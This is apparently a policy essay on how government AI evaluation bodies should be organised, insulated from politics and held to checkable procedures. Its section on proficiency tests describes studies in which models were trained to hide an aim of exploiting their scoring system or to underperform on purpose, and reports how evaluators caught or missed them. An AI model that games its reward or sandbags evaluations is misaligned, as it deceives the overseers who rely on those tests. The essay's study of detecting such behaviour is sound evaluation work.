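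A hybrid gives measurement to the central body and the judgement of acceptable risk to the domain regulators:

| Design | Who measures | Who decides what risk is acceptable | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central evaluator | One body | The same body, or ministers | Little knowledge of each setting |
| Domain specialists | Each regulator | Each regulator | Duplicated work and scores that can't be compared |
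| Hybrid | One body supplies methods, and regulators add tests for their setting | Each regulator | Choices of method can hide choices of value |

NIST already does something similar for chemistry. It sells soil samples with certified amounts of lead, which laboratories use to check their instruments, while the EPA decides how much lead in soil is hazardous.

The hybrid helps to separate legitimate differences from inconsistency. Suppose the central body finds that a model makes a serious error in 0.2 per cent of tasks, both in calculating doses and in processing payments. A health regulator might reject that rate because an overdose can kill, while a bank supervisor might accept it because the bank can reverse a payment. If the regulators had each measured the rate themselves and found 0.1 and 1 per cent, nobody could tell whether their verdicts differed because of the stakes or because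 of their test harnesses.

Sunstein (2014), in *From Technocrat to Democrat*, suggests a similar way to ease the tension between experts and democracy. Someone accountable would make the final policy judgements, and procedural safeguards would ensure that officials used technical expertise. Kalkar and colleagues likewise argue that IVOs should not decide for themselves which risks call for regulation. They also cite a survey in which respondents rated IVOs combined with other mechanisms at least as highly as IVOs alone for catching real harms. But the survey measured opinion rather than performance, and it covered a broader idea than the hybrid described here.

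The hybrid's weak point is that methods often contain value judgements. If a central body wrote one scoring rule for debatable cases, such as an agent that pauses partway through a malicious task, it would partly decide how cautious hospitals and banks should be. Domain regulators would therefore need the individual results as well as the final score, so they could apply their own rule.

The hybrid still leaves general chatbots without a domain regulator. The central body could test them, but someone accountable would have to decide how much risk is acceptable. Citizen panels like those of the Public Agenda Foundation might help. In a 2025 survey cited by Kalkar and colleagues, 56 per cent of Americans trusted "independent subject matter experts" to develop guardrails for AI. The survey came from Fathom, an organisation that promotes IVOs. People who trust experts to write guardrails also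 may not trust them to choose the level of risk.

### Whether experts agree

All three designs assume that trained people will reach similar verdicts on similar cases. That assumption needs testing, because the American immigration judges who granted asylum at such different rates were also trained.

Fingerprint examiners are a good group to study because each comparison has a right answer. In 2011, Bradford Ulery and colleagues published a study of 169 examiners in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. The researchers built 744 pairs of prints, each with a clean print and a smudged or partial one like those found at crime scenes, and knew which pairs came from the same finger. Each examiner judged about 100 pairs and could call each one a match, not a match, or inconclusive.

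The examiners declared a false match in 0.1 per cent of the relevant comparisons, and five people made all of these errors. They wrongly ruled out a true match in 7.5 per cent of cases, and 85 per cent of the examiners did this at least once. No second examiner repeated any of the false matches, so an independent check would have caught them all.

Seventy-two of the examiners judged some of the same pairs again about seven months later. They repeated roughly nine in ten of their earlier matches and exclusions, and most of the answers that changed became inconclusive. Experts can therefore disagree with their own earlier verdicts, a kind of inconsistency called occasion noise.

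These figures suggest that expertise reduces error without removing it, and that experts can share an unwritten leaning. The examiners took far more care to avoid accusing an innocent person than to avoid letting a guilty one go. That may well be the right balance for a criminal court, but an AI evaluator with the same habit would miss many more dangers than it falsely reported. Nobody would notice this unless the evaluator was tested on cases with known answers.

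### Open and blind proficiency tests

Ulery's examiners knew they were taking part in a study. People often take more care when they know this, so examiners probably perform better in an open test than in their usual work.

A study published by the US Centers for Disease Control in 1985 tested 13 laboratories that screened urine for 262 methadone clinics. The researchers prepared samples that contained known drugs, or none, and had them submitted as if they came from patients. Individual laboratories missed between 11 and 94 per cent of the samples containing barbiturates, and between 0 and 100 per cent of those containing cocaine. The researchers concluded that the laboratories handled samples more carefully when they knew they were being tested. The US government introduced a strict certification scheme for workplace drug testing a few years later, so the results are a poor guide to today's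 laboratories. But they show that a laboratory can pass an open test and still do poor routine work.

Blind tests are harder to arrange because the sample has to arrive through the usual channel with believable paperwork. The Houston Forensic Science Center has shown that a working laboratory can run them. Between 2015 and 2018, its quality staff put 973 made-up samples into ordinary casework in areas including drugs, firearms and fingerprints. Analysts completed 901 of them and recognised only 51 as tests.

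### Proficiency tests for AI evaluators

The joint testing exercises compared institutes on ordinary models whose true abilities nobody knew, so they could show where institutes disagreed but not which was right. Measuring error requires a model with a deliberately planted property. A developer could train a model to hide its skill in an obscure programming language, then give it to evaluators who are looking for concealed abilities. A harmless skill is better for this than a real one in biology because nobody has to create something dangerous to run the test.

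The test also needs clean models as controls. Without them, a team that called every model deceptive would get a perfect score, even if it couldn't tell faulty models from clean ones. Even with controls, the results may not fully apply to real faults, because a trait that researchers add in a few days of training could be easier or harder to find than one that emerged on its own.

Researchers have published at least two tests of whether evaluators can discover a model's hidden aim. In one, published in March 2025, Anthropic's researchers trained a model to exploit errors in the system that scored its answers, then gave it to four teams without telling them about this aim. Three teams discovered it. The fourth team, which could only send the model questions and had no access to its internal workings or training data, did not. A test with four teams is weak evidence, but it supports the evaluators'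 case for deeper access.

UK AISI and its collaborators published a harder test that December, of whether evaluators can detect models that deliberately perform below their ability. One team prepared five models, some of which underperformed on purpose, and another team could not reliably tell which. Training on a single correct example brought out the full ability of the underperforming models, but it sometimes improved the honest models too, which caused false alarms.

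In both exercises, the teams knew that a fault might be present and were looking for one. There seems to be no published case of anyone secretly including a model with a planted fault in an evaluation body's routine work. To do so, a developer would have to submit the altered model as an ordinary release candidate, and only a few people outside the testing team could know about the fault. This would be harder with open-weight models, because testers usually download them themselves.

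The number of cases is also a problem. If an evaluator finds all of *k* planted faults, the lower 95 per cent limit on its detection rate is

0.05^(1/*k*).

For five faults this is 0.55, so an evaluator that detected all five could still miss nearly half of all faults. Showing a detection rate of at least 90 per cent takes 29 successes in a row. For CAISI, 29 full-length dummy evaluations would have increased the total it had completed by May 2026 by more than two-thirds.

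Planting smaller items, such as transcripts, would take less work than planting models. If reviewers read 10,000 transcripts of a model's behaviour in a year, an overseer could add 100 with known answers and increase the workload by only 1 per cent. This would measure whether reviewers recognise dangerous behaviour, but a body would still need an occasional planted model to measure whether its testers can bring that behaviour out.

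Evaluation bodies could publish these results more easily than most of their findings, because a planted fault reveals no flaw in a product on sale. A table of misses and false alarms, with margins of error, would let a health regulator judge how far to rely on a central evaluator's report. In a hybrid system, the central body could also send models with planted faults to the domain regulators' own testers, much as NIST supplies certified soil samples to laboratories. Someone else, perhaps another country's institute, would have to prepare the cases used to test the central body.

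## Insulation from politics

An evaluation body with excellent testers can still fail the public if politicians dismiss its director, stop its reports or make decisions without it. According to press reports, all three happened to CAISI in 2026. Most of the evidence comes from unnamed sources, and the official statements are short and vague.

### CAISI in 2026

Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became CAISI's director in April and left the post four days later. Transformer reports that the White House stepped in to remove him. A Wall Street Journal story carried by Hindustan Times reports that the White House asked him to resign, and that some officials, speaking anonymously, blamed the administration's feud with Anthropic. A government could reasonably worry about a director testing his former employer, but this one knew Burns's background when it hired him.

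At about the same time, the White House gained a share in running the centre. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays a report by the news site The Information that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited two White House officials to co-manage it. They were Michael Kratsios, who directs the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, whose office later asked companies to let American agencies test new models before British agencies did. The Information cited an unnamed senior Commerce Department official.

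President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. The next week, unnamed sources told the Journal that Cairncross and other officials had instructed CAISI to stop publishing model assessments while agencies implemented the order. The Journal linked the instruction to growing national security concerns. White House spokeswoman Liz Huston said that numerous agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda and that Cairncross was doing excellent work. She did not confirm the instruction or give a reason for it.

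The order lends some support to a security reason. According to CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order*, testing under the order is subject to confidentiality and nondisclosure requirements. These could justify silence about an unreleased American model, but not about a Chinese open-weight one. The halt has also outlasted at least part of its stated purpose, since the administration finalised its testing framework in August and the centre had still not resumed publishing assessments in November.

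CAISI also had little say in the government's main decisions about particular models. Transformer describes the export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable as the result of a contest for influence among people close to the president, including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, Chief of Staff Susie Wiles and former AI adviser David Sacks. It cites a Politico list of seven officials who took part in the first discussions of Mythos, none of whom worked at CAISI. Chris Fall, who had replaced Burns, held technical meetings with Anthropic the following Monday. Bessent and Wiles later pressed the Commerce Department to help reopen access to the models. Transformer adds that CAISI had a similarly small role when the administration delayed and then approved GPT-5.6.

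Ignoring a finding is different from suppressing it. Export controls involve trade and diplomacy, and a testing centre has no special knowledge of either. But if officials restricted a model because of what it could do, they should have given some weight to the government's own measurements.

Fall resigned as the centre's director in July (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). *Trump's head of AI safety agency just resigned* (Collins, 2026) notes that nobody gave a reason, so his departure is weak evidence of political pressure. The head of NIST has since also served as acting director. In August, members of Congress began asking why the reports had stopped. That autumn the centre became CAISSI, a name that includes the president's preferred term, "Super Intelligence".

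On 12 October, The Information reported that the administration planned to move three senior officials from the centre to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official told the site that the move was needed because of poor coordination with the Commerce Department. Reuters could not immediately reach the White House or the department for comment.

ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), an Associated Press story of 8 November, bases its account of the informal reporting arrangement on two former officials. The White House did not answer specific questions about it. The October and November reports may describe the same change, and they cite different kinds of source, so the White House probably now has more control over the centre. Neither report contains evidence that anyone altered a finding.

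### Five tools of insulation

A founding statute puts a body's existence and duties into law, so a minister can't abolish it or reassign its work by memo. CAISI has no such statute. The AI Security and Innovation Act, which a House committee considered in June, would write CAISI's current functions into law, and Transformer expects this to protect it from a hostile administration. The protection depends on the wording. The June instruction would have been unlawful if a statute had required CAISI to publish assessments, but not if it had only allowed CAISI to publish them.

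Fixed terms are meant to outlast the politicians who make the appointments, but by themselves they protect very little. The FBI director has a ten-year term, but President Trump dismissed James Comey in 2017, less than four years into his. Terms work better on a board whose members leave at different times. If five members serve seven-year terms that end at even intervals, one seat falls vacant every 1.4 years. A new president would then wait between 2.8 and 4.2 years to fill a majority of the seats, unless members left early or the president could dismiss them.

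Protection from removal closes that gap by allowing dismissal only for stated causes, such as neglect of duty. American lawyers have argued about this tool more than any other, and the Supreme Court has now largely taken it away from regulatory commissions.

Independent funding prevents politicians from punishing a body through its annual budget. But it is not much use if the president can fire at will the person who must request the money. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau draws its money from the Federal Reserve, an arrangement the Supreme Court upheld in 2024. In February 2025 an acting director whom President Trump had just installed declined to request the next payment.

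A right to publish lets a body release findings without anyone else's approval. The US Chemical Safety Board, which investigates industrial accidents, has an unusually strong one because its founding law exempts its reports from review by any other federal agency. The first Trump administration repeatedly proposed closing the board, but Congress kept funding it.

The three government bodies have few of these protections:

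| Tool | CAISI | UK AISI | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founding statute | None | None; it is part of a government department | Created by a Commission decision; the AI Act sets out the Commission's powers |
| Fixed term for its head | None in law | None in law | None in law |
| Protection from removal | None for the director in practice; civil service rules for career staff | Civil service rules | EU staff rules |
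| Independent funding | None; annual appropriations and a government loan | None; its department's budget | None; the EU budget |
| Right to publish findings | None | None in law, though it publishes regularly | None specific to evaluations, and the AI Act protects trade secrets |

UK AISI has published much more freely than CAISI, although the two have almost the same legal protection. The difference seems to come from the attitude of ministers, which could change after an election or a dispute with the US government. The EU treaties forbid members of the Commission to take instructions from national governments, so the AI Office has some protection from the French and German governments. It has much less protection from the Commission's own leaders, who also negotiate trade with the United States.

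### *Trump v. Slaughter*

In March 2025 President Trump dismissed the two Democratic members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law. The FTC's statute allowed him to remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, and he alleged none of these. Rebecca Slaughter, one of the two, sued. On 29 June 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, six of the nine Supreme Court justices held that the restriction was unconstitutional.

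The majority reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to one president, who must be able to dismiss the people who exercise it for him. The FTC writes binding rules, decides cases internally and sues companies in federal court, and the majority counted all of this as executive power. It overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 decision that had upheld the same restriction. Justice Sonia Sotomayor's dissent objected that the Constitution does not mention removal and that independent agencies had existed since 1887.

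The decision did not change the position of CAISI's director, who never had this protection, but it limits what Congress could set up in CAISI's place. If Congress created a commission that licensed frontier models and fined developers, the president could almost certainly dismiss its members at will.

A body that only tests and reports is a harder case. The Court declined to define the limits of executive power, and it cited an earlier case that distinguished powers "of an investigative and informative nature" from the power to sue. This leaves some room for a protected evaluator. However, National Law Review's *Supreme Court Slaughters Humprey’s Executor* (2026) notes that the dissent listed the Chemical Safety Board, which can only investigate and recommend, among the agencies whose protection is now in doubt.

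A legal right of access might make the problem worse. In the majority's view, an agency exercises executive power whenever it carries out a law against private parties, and forcing a developer to hand over a model could well count as doing so. An American evaluator might therefore have to choose between the power to compel access, which would make it less dependent on developers, and protection from the president. Congress could give the power to a separate agency and leave the testing to a protected body, but the president could then tell that agency not to use the power.

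The Federal Reserve is the main exception so far, though accounts differ on how secure that exception is. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) reads *Trump v. Cook*, decided the same day, as upholding removal protections for Fed governors. Bomboy's *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* (2026) describes a narrower ruling that the administration had not let a governor argue her case. On either reading, the exception rests on the history of central banking, which a new AI agency would not have.

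Congress could avoid the problem by placing the evaluator in the legislative branch. The head of the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, serves a 15-year term and can be removed only by Congress. An AI evaluator there would be safe from the White House but exposed to pressure from Congress. It would also have to rely on developers' consent or on an executive agency for access, because the Supreme Court held in 1986 that an official whom Congress can remove may not execute the laws.

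### Protection without tenure

The Congressional Research Service lists several tools that remain available, including Senate confirmation, procedural rules, and requirements for a quorum or a supermajority. Most of these were designed for regulators, and some would harm an evaluator. A quorum rule stops a regulator from imposing duties when too few members are present, but it would also let a president silence an evaluator by dismissing enough of its board. The National Labor Relations Board lost its quorum this way in January 2025. A supermajority rule would let a minority block an unwelcome finding.

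When a regulator does nothing, companies are left free to act, whereas inaction by an evaluator leaves the public uninformed. An evaluator therefore needs rules that make it hard to withhold findings. For example, a statute could require it to send every completed assessment to a congressional committee by a fixed date, and require any official who delays one to give written reasons. The president could still dismiss the director, but the dismissal alone would not remove the legal duty to send the report.

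Rachel Barkow, a law professor at New York University, had argued in *Insulating Agencies* (2010) that lawyers paid too much attention to removal. Her concern was capture. Companies that fail to persuade an agency can try the politicians who oversee it. Protection from politicians can thus also be protection from industry. She looked at other features of an agency's design:

- where its money comes from;
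- which jobs its officials may take before and after they serve;
- whether another agency can block its decisions;
- whether it can produce and release information that mobilises the public.

The Consumer Product Safety Commission shows why these features matter. The law protected its members from removal, but its staff shrank from almost 1,000 in 1980 to about 400 in 2007, the year of large recalls of toys with lead paint. Its statute also generally requires it to let a manufacturer comment before it publicly names a product, which has slowed its warnings to consumers.

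Most of Barkow's features remain available after *Slaughter*. Congress can still restrict the jobs that evaluators take, appropriate money for several years at a time and require publication. An exemption from White House review is less secure, because a president who can dismiss an agency's leaders can also tell them to submit their work for review. The Congressional Research Service notes that the decision may also affect civil service protections for career staff and the removal of "inferior officers", who work under a superior appointed by the president.

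### What selective silence does to the evidence

Politicians' power to suppress findings mainly affects what readers can infer from the published reports as a group, since alarming ones may be missing. An alarming report that does reach the public is no less credible because officials could have stopped it. People who want evaluators insulated therefore slightly overstate their case when they argue that nobody can trust a finding that politicians could have suppressed.

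Suppose a body completes 100 evaluations and finds a serious fault in 20 of them. Officials withhold 15 of those 20 reports, and 10 of the other 80 for ordinary reasons of secrecy. The public sees 75 reports, of which 5 describe a serious fault, and infers a fault rate of 6.7 per cent when the true rate is 20 per cent. If the body disclosed that officials had withheld 25 reports, readers could at least work out that the rate lay between 5 and 30 per cent.

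CAISI's complete halt in publishing assessments is less misleading than a selective halt would be. The public learns nothing from the unpublished assessments, but it isn't shown a biased sample. If publication resumes and each report needs White House approval, the published sample could be biased without the public being able to tell.

Political control can also make findings too harsh. Engadget's *Trump signs scaled-back AI cybersecurity order* quotes Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy & Technology, who warned that an opaque process could let an administration block a model for political reasons under a security pretext. He had not yet seen the order's final text. Anthropic had reason to worry about this in 2026, given the reports about Burns and the export controls on its models. No public evidence shows that politics shaped a technical finding against the company, but outsiders couldn't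 check because CAISI had stopped publishing.

### Accountability, secrecy and access to power

The main argument against insulation, made by the majority in *Slaughter*, is that if a president can't dismiss the people who use public power, voters can't tell whom to blame when it is used badly. The majority added that agencies protected from the president often become more obedient to Congress, so removing one source of political pressure may strengthen another. This argument is strong for a body that can delay a model or order its withdrawal. Pildes and Sunstein's cancer example illustrates a related point, that experts have no special authority over how to weigh different kinds of harm.

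But the argument is about the use of power, and measuring how often a model attempts an attack is not obviously a use of power. A president who wants to release a risky model can defend that choice to voters whether or not the measurement is public. Voters can judge the choice better if they know what the president knew.

A report that explains how to exploit an unpatched flaw could cause the harm that the test was meant to prevent, and security agencies are often better placed than a civilian institute to judge that risk. This justifies withholding technical details and sometimes delaying a whole report, but not an indefinite halt to publication that includes routine comparisons of models already on sale.

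Some people quoted by the Associated Press thought that placing CAISI nearer the president could bring it more prominence and perhaps more money. There is some support for this in Britain, where Jade Leung, UK AISI's chief technology officer, also advises the prime minister on AI. Transformer credits the institute with more influence across government than CAISI has, although neither has regulatory powers. A body further from political leaders might be better protected from interference, but ministers might not read its reports.

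In Britain, though, the institute's closeness to government has mostly meant that its advice reaches ministers. There is no report of ministers telling it to stop publishing. The White House had reportedly helped manage CAISI since April, but the centre still played only a small part in the Mythos and GPT-5.6 decisions. That is a short period to judge from, but it suggests that access to people in power doesn't automatically give an evaluator influence over their decisions.

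An isolated body may also look to industry for support. The political scientist Samuel Huntington argued in 1952 that this had happened to the Interstate Commerce Commission, which regulated American railways. The commission was independent of the president and needed allies in Congress, and Huntington found that the railways had become its most reliable defenders. CAISI has shown signs of a similar need. OpenAI defended it in talks with administration officials and asked policymakers to increase its funding. A developer might have good reasons to want a competent tester, but a body that depends on the companies it tests for its survival has a reason to keep them content.

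### Bias in White House review

White House review of the centre's findings would have a long precedent. Since 1981, the White House budget office has reviewed major rules before agencies issue them, mostly through OIRA, the unit Breyer wanted to strengthen. Supporters hoped central review would coordinate the agencies and restrain overzealous ones. Bagley and Revesz (2006), in *Centralized Oversight of the Regulatory State*, argue that it restrained agencies far more than it coordinated them.

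They trace this to the design of the process. OIRA asked whether a rule was too strict for the benefits it brought, but seldom whether a stricter rule would bring greater net benefits. It gave little attention to decisions to deregulate and generally none to an agency's failure to act. Its small staff also caused delays, which favoured existing rules. They cite a 2003 General Accounting Office (GAO) study of 393 rules from a one-year period, which found that 17 had changed significantly during review, 14 of them from the EPA.

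Seventeen rules are only about 4 per cent of the total, so review left most rules largely unchanged. The count may understate the effect of review, since an agency that expects objections can weaken a rule before submitting it. OIRA also sometimes encouraged regulation. In 2001 its head, John Graham, began sending "prompt letters" that urged agencies to consider new rules, including one on labelling trans fats in food. OIRA sent few of these letters compared with the hundreds of rules it reviewed each year.

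One-sided review creates bias even if the reviewer never makes a mistake. Suppose an evaluator's danger scores are right on average, with normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of 5 points. A White House office checks every score that is too high and corrects it perfectly, but never checks the scores that are too low. The average error after review is

−5/√(2π) ≈ −2.0.

The published scores now understate the danger by two points on average, although each correction made a score more accurate. An office that worried only about security might check the low scores instead, and its published scores would then overstate the danger. To avoid both errors, the office would have to choose findings for review regardless of whether they are alarming or reassuring.

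Bagley and Revesz also reject the assumption that a White House office is free of the pressures that affect agencies. The history of Executive Order 14409 supports their view. An early draft gave the government 90 days with a new model, and Engadget reports that some industry officials wanted as few as 14. The president postponed the signing after pressure from the industry, and the final order allows up to 30 days. According to CyberScoop, the order also gives companies significant influence over which models it covers. The companies evidently had ready access to the White House, though 30 days may be a sensible compromise.

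They would keep central review but have it concentrate on coordination, such as common scientific guidelines. Coordination was also the reason given for moving CAISSI's officials in October, and it is a fair one, since the NSA, the Treasury and several other agencies share the work under the order. But the White House could coordinate schedules and access without approving the text of findings.

### Protecting the finding and leaving the decision to politicians

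Many of these arguments support a division of labour. An insulated body would measure what a model does and publish or deliver the result, and an elected or politically accountable official would decide what to do about it.

Economic forecasting offers some evidence that insulation from politics can work. Governments like optimistic forecasts because these make spending plans look affordable. In a 2011 study of 33 countries, the economist Jeffrey Frankel found that official forecasts of the budget balance were too optimistic by an average of 0.2 per cent of GDP one year ahead and 1.5 per cent three years ahead. Chile's forecasts did not have this bias. Its government decides how much to spend, but independent panels estimate the economy's trend growth and the long-run price of copper, the country's main export. Chile is only one country, though, and its budget institutions differ from those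 elsewhere in other ways too. Budget forecasts can also be checked against the actual figures, while AI evaluations can seldom be checked so clearly.

Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility produces official forecasts under a 2011 law that gives it complete discretion over its judgements. The government was still able to bypass it in September 2022, when the chancellor, Kwasi Kwarteng, announced about £45 billion of tax cuts without asking for a forecast, although the office had offered one. Investors sold British government bonds, and the government soon reversed most of the cuts. A 2024 law now lets the office publish an assessment of major measures even if the chancellor doesn't ask for it. An AI evaluator would similarly need the right to start an evaluation itself, as well as access to the model.

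The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) points out that the American order of June gives the director of the NSA authority both to set the classified standard for a covered frontier model and to determine which models meet it. No outsider can catch an error. The paper proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the evaluation standards, while federal agencies keep the final authorisation.

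These centres already have secure buildings and technical staff, but the proposal deals with capture by developers better than with political control. Limits on the centres' outside work mean they don't depend on AI developers for money, though they still depend on the government. The Department of Defense sponsors several of them and also contains the NSA, so a centre that embarrassed the NSA could risk its next contract.

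If the division had applied to CAISI in 2026, it would have changed only some events. The White House could still have removed Burns. A duty to publish would have made the June halt unlawful, though the centre could still have withheld details where security required it. Bessent, Wiles and the others could still have imposed and lifted the controls on Mythos for their own reasons, but Congress would have had CAISI's measurements to compare with those reasons.

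Even a protected finding can go unread, a problem that aviation law partly addresses. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes but can't change the rules. When it sends a recommendation to the Secretary of Transportation, the secretary must by law reply in writing within 90 days and give reasons for any refusal. That would be too slow for an unreleased AI model, since the order allows only 30 days for the whole review, so a duty to reply within a few days would work better. The official would still make the decision, but there would be a record of what the official knew at the time.

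## Procedural rules that make an evaluation checkable

Even if a statute had required CAISI to publish its assessments, readers could not have told whether its testers chose a threshold after seeing the score, or ran a test five times and reported the most convenient result. Procedural rules require evaluators to leave a record that others can compare with what they did. These rules make errors and favours easier to find if somebody looks, though they don't make testers more skilled or honest.

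### Before the test: a registered plan

Evaluators register a plan by giving someone else a dated copy before seeing any results. For a frontier model, the plan should state the question, the exact model version, the deployment domain, the harness, the threshold, and the rule for applying that threshold to an uncertain score.

Registration matters because evaluators can otherwise choose among methods when they already know which answer each one gives. In the earlier example of a model whose true score of 52 is just above the threshold of 50, a single test puts it below the line about 34 per cent of the time. If the evaluators try five reasonable harnesses with independent errors, at least one score falls below 50 with probability

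1 − 0.655⁵ ≈ 0.88.

An evaluator who wants to please the developer can report that score, while one who wants an alarming result will find at least one score above 50 more than 99 per cent of the time. Registration therefore reduces inconsistency and the opportunity for capture. It also helps expose narrow focus and arbitrary selection if the body states in the plan which domains it leaves out and why it chose this model.

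Medicine has the best evidence that registration changes results. In 2015, Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin compared 55 large heart and lung trials that the US government had funded. Seventeen of the 30 trials published before 2000 found a significant benefit, compared with 2 of the 25 published later, when researchers were registering their main outcome in advance. Better routine care may also have made new treatments look less impressive, so registration probably doesn't explain the whole change.

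Researchers can register a plan and then ignore it. Ben Goldacre and colleagues checked 67 trials in five leading medical journals against their registered outcomes and found discrepancies serious enough for a correction letter in 58 of them. An AI evaluator could also write a plan so vague that any test would fit it, or register the plan after a private trial run. Testers need trial runs to debug a harness, so the plan should list them.

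### During the test: logs, runs and limits on access

Logs record each prompt, tool call, answer and score. A second reviewer can use them to rescore the same attempts without new access to the model, and so distinguish disagreements about scoring from those caused by the harness. The American, British and Singaporean institutes needed each other's logs to explain their different scores for Llama.

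An evaluator can evade this rule by deleting unsuccessful sessions. This is risky with a closed model, because the developer's servers also record how many requests the evaluator sent. If both sides deposited a daily count of requests with a third party, neither could later remove attempts unnoticed.

The record should also give the number of runs and the rule for stopping. A team that stops testing once the score crosses a threshold biases the result. Stopping when the margin of error is small enough is much safer, because the decision doesn't depend on which verdict the score supports. NIST's AI 800-3 gives guidance on estimating that margin with generalised linear mixed models, which can account separately for question difficulty and for variation between attempts. It illustrates the method with 22 frontier models on three common benchmarks.

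Recording the limits on an evaluator's access helps expose capture through withheld models or logs. Brundage and colleagues observe that access usually depends on custom contracts whose terms are rarely public. Adan and colleagues recommend that joint testing programmes put access terms in writing, share them with all participants and make them last several years. They found no public record of how long Kenya's access in the third joint exercise lasted or whether it could be renewed.

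Developers rarely need to refuse access outright, because a slow answer can have the same effect. Evaluators should therefore record when they ask for something and when they receive it. European Commission Implementing Regulation 2026/1755 partly addresses slow access. Under it, a decision requesting access to a model must specify the technical means, the conditions and the time limit. The decision may also set minimum connection speeds, so that a provider can't comply by offering an interface too slow for testing.

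### After the test: reasons, reply, replication and appeal

Written reasons show how an evaluator got from a score to a verdict. They are particularly useful when the evaluator treats a new model differently from an earlier one with a similar score. In *FCC v. Fox* (2009), the US Supreme Court held that an agency may change its policy, but must acknowledge the change and give good reasons for it. Under a similar rule, an evaluator could flag a model that scored 48 after clearing another with the same score, but would have to explain what was different.

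A clever writer can find some difference between any two models to justify treating them differently, or use the same stock paragraph in every report. The body can limit this by stating in advance which differences count, such as the tools a model can use or the number of people exposed to it. The stated reasons can also leave out disagreement among the testers. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a reporting standard under which reports include notable disagreements over how to interpret the results and how long the developer allowed for interpreting them before deployment. A reader who learns that testers had one day to interpret the results can give less weight to a confident conclusion.

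The developer's right of reply mainly prevents factual errors. A developer may know that the tester used an outdated interface or that a safeguard was switched off by accident. Brundage and colleagues want companies to have structured opportunities to correct such errors without unduly influencing the conclusions. But a company can use the same opportunity to ask for softer wording. METR and Redwood changed the tone and emphasis of their Hugging Face report after OpenAI commented. The US Government Accountability Office handles replies more openly by printing agencies' comments with its reports. An AI evaluator could do the same and list every change it made in response.

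Replication can mean rerunning the first team's code, which catches mistakes in execution, or testing the same question with a new harness, which also catches some mistakes in design. Replication addresses inconsistency directly and makes capture harder. If an overseer picks a fifth of all reports at random for replication, an evaluator who slants ten reports has about an 89 per cent chance of having at least one of them replicated (1 − 0.8¹⁰).

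Replication fails if the developer chooses a friendly second team or retires the model version before that team starts. Developers would therefore have to keep the tested version available for a fixed period. Few currently promise anything like this. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives one developer's framework 25 per cent for replication by third parties, because the developer offers to work with outside testers only when it considers this necessary. The same framework gets 75 per cent for sharing results with relevant stakeholders. These scores assess written promises rather than conduct, but developers plausibly find it easier to release a result than to let someone else reproduce it.

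An appeal lets a new decision-maker correct a verdict, but usually only the company has the standing and money to bring one. If developers challenge every false alarm and nobody challenges false reassurance, the verdicts that survive will be biased towards finding models safe. A hospital or consumer group should therefore be able to appeal against a favourable finding. To keep companies from using appeals to delay bad news, the original finding could stay public during the appeal, with a note that the company disputes it.

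### What AEF-1, STREAM, NIST and the EU require

No existing instrument covers every step from registration to appeal. AEF-1 comes from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of independent evaluators, and covers the terms on which outsiders test a developer's model. The other three instruments cover benchmark reports, benchmark methods and the Commission's proceedings.

| Instrument and version | What it covers | Main requirements | What it leaves open |
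|---|---|---|---|
| AEF-1, version 1, December 2025 | Third-party evaluations | Minimum conditions for independence, access and transparency | Whether the test is valid |
| STREAM, version 1, August 2025 | Reports on chemical and biological benchmarks | Model version, active safeguards, a sample item, number of items and runs, uncertainty, a human or other comparison, and conditions that would falsify the conclusion | The quality of the test itself |
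| NIST AI 800-2, first public draft, January 2026 | Automated benchmarks of language models and agents | Practices for choosing objectives and tests, running them, and analysing and reporting results | Tests by human attackers and studies of real use |
| EU Regulation 2026/1755, in force since August 2026 | The Commission's evaluations and its proceedings for fines | Written access decisions, selection of independent experts, and a company's right to comment and see the file | The design and scoring of the test |

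Only the EU regulation is binding. Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* lists its provisions on written observations on preliminary findings, access to the file, protection of confidential information and limitation periods. These rules apply mainly to proceedings that may end in a fine, so they protect a company against punishment more than they help outsiders check a finding. The AI Act also lets the EU's Court of Justice review a fine in full, including its amount. LexisNexis' *Commission consults on EU AI Act implementing regulation for evaluations and proceedings* describes the March draft as covering access to source code and model weights as well as public interfaces, which is deeper access than most private evaluators get.

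STREAM comes closest to requiring registration, but it only calls for a report to disclose whether the evaluators registered their falsification conditions, so a developer could truthfully answer "no" and still comply. This is sensible for a reporting standard, because a reader who sees "no" knows to trust the threshold less. McCaslin and colleagues also state that STREAM grades the reporting and not the underlying evaluation, so a full score doesn't mean that the test was good.

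NIST's guidance is voluntary too. NIST took comments on its draft *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* until 31 March 2026 and promised guidelines for other types of evaluation later. In August it issued another draft, AI 200-2, for comment. According to the American National Standards Institute (ANSI, 2026), this draft offers a four-stage method for building customised tests instead of relying on one test for everyone. A hospital might get a more relevant test this way, but two hospitals that each built their own would find it harder to compare results.

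In July, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a network of government institutes, published its *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026). The document addresses third-party evaluators but excludes some of the most informative tests of frontier models, namely agentic tests and red-teaming, in which people try to make a model misbehave. Neither this document, STREAM's benchmark checklist nor NIST's draft on automated benchmarks would cover METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face break-in.

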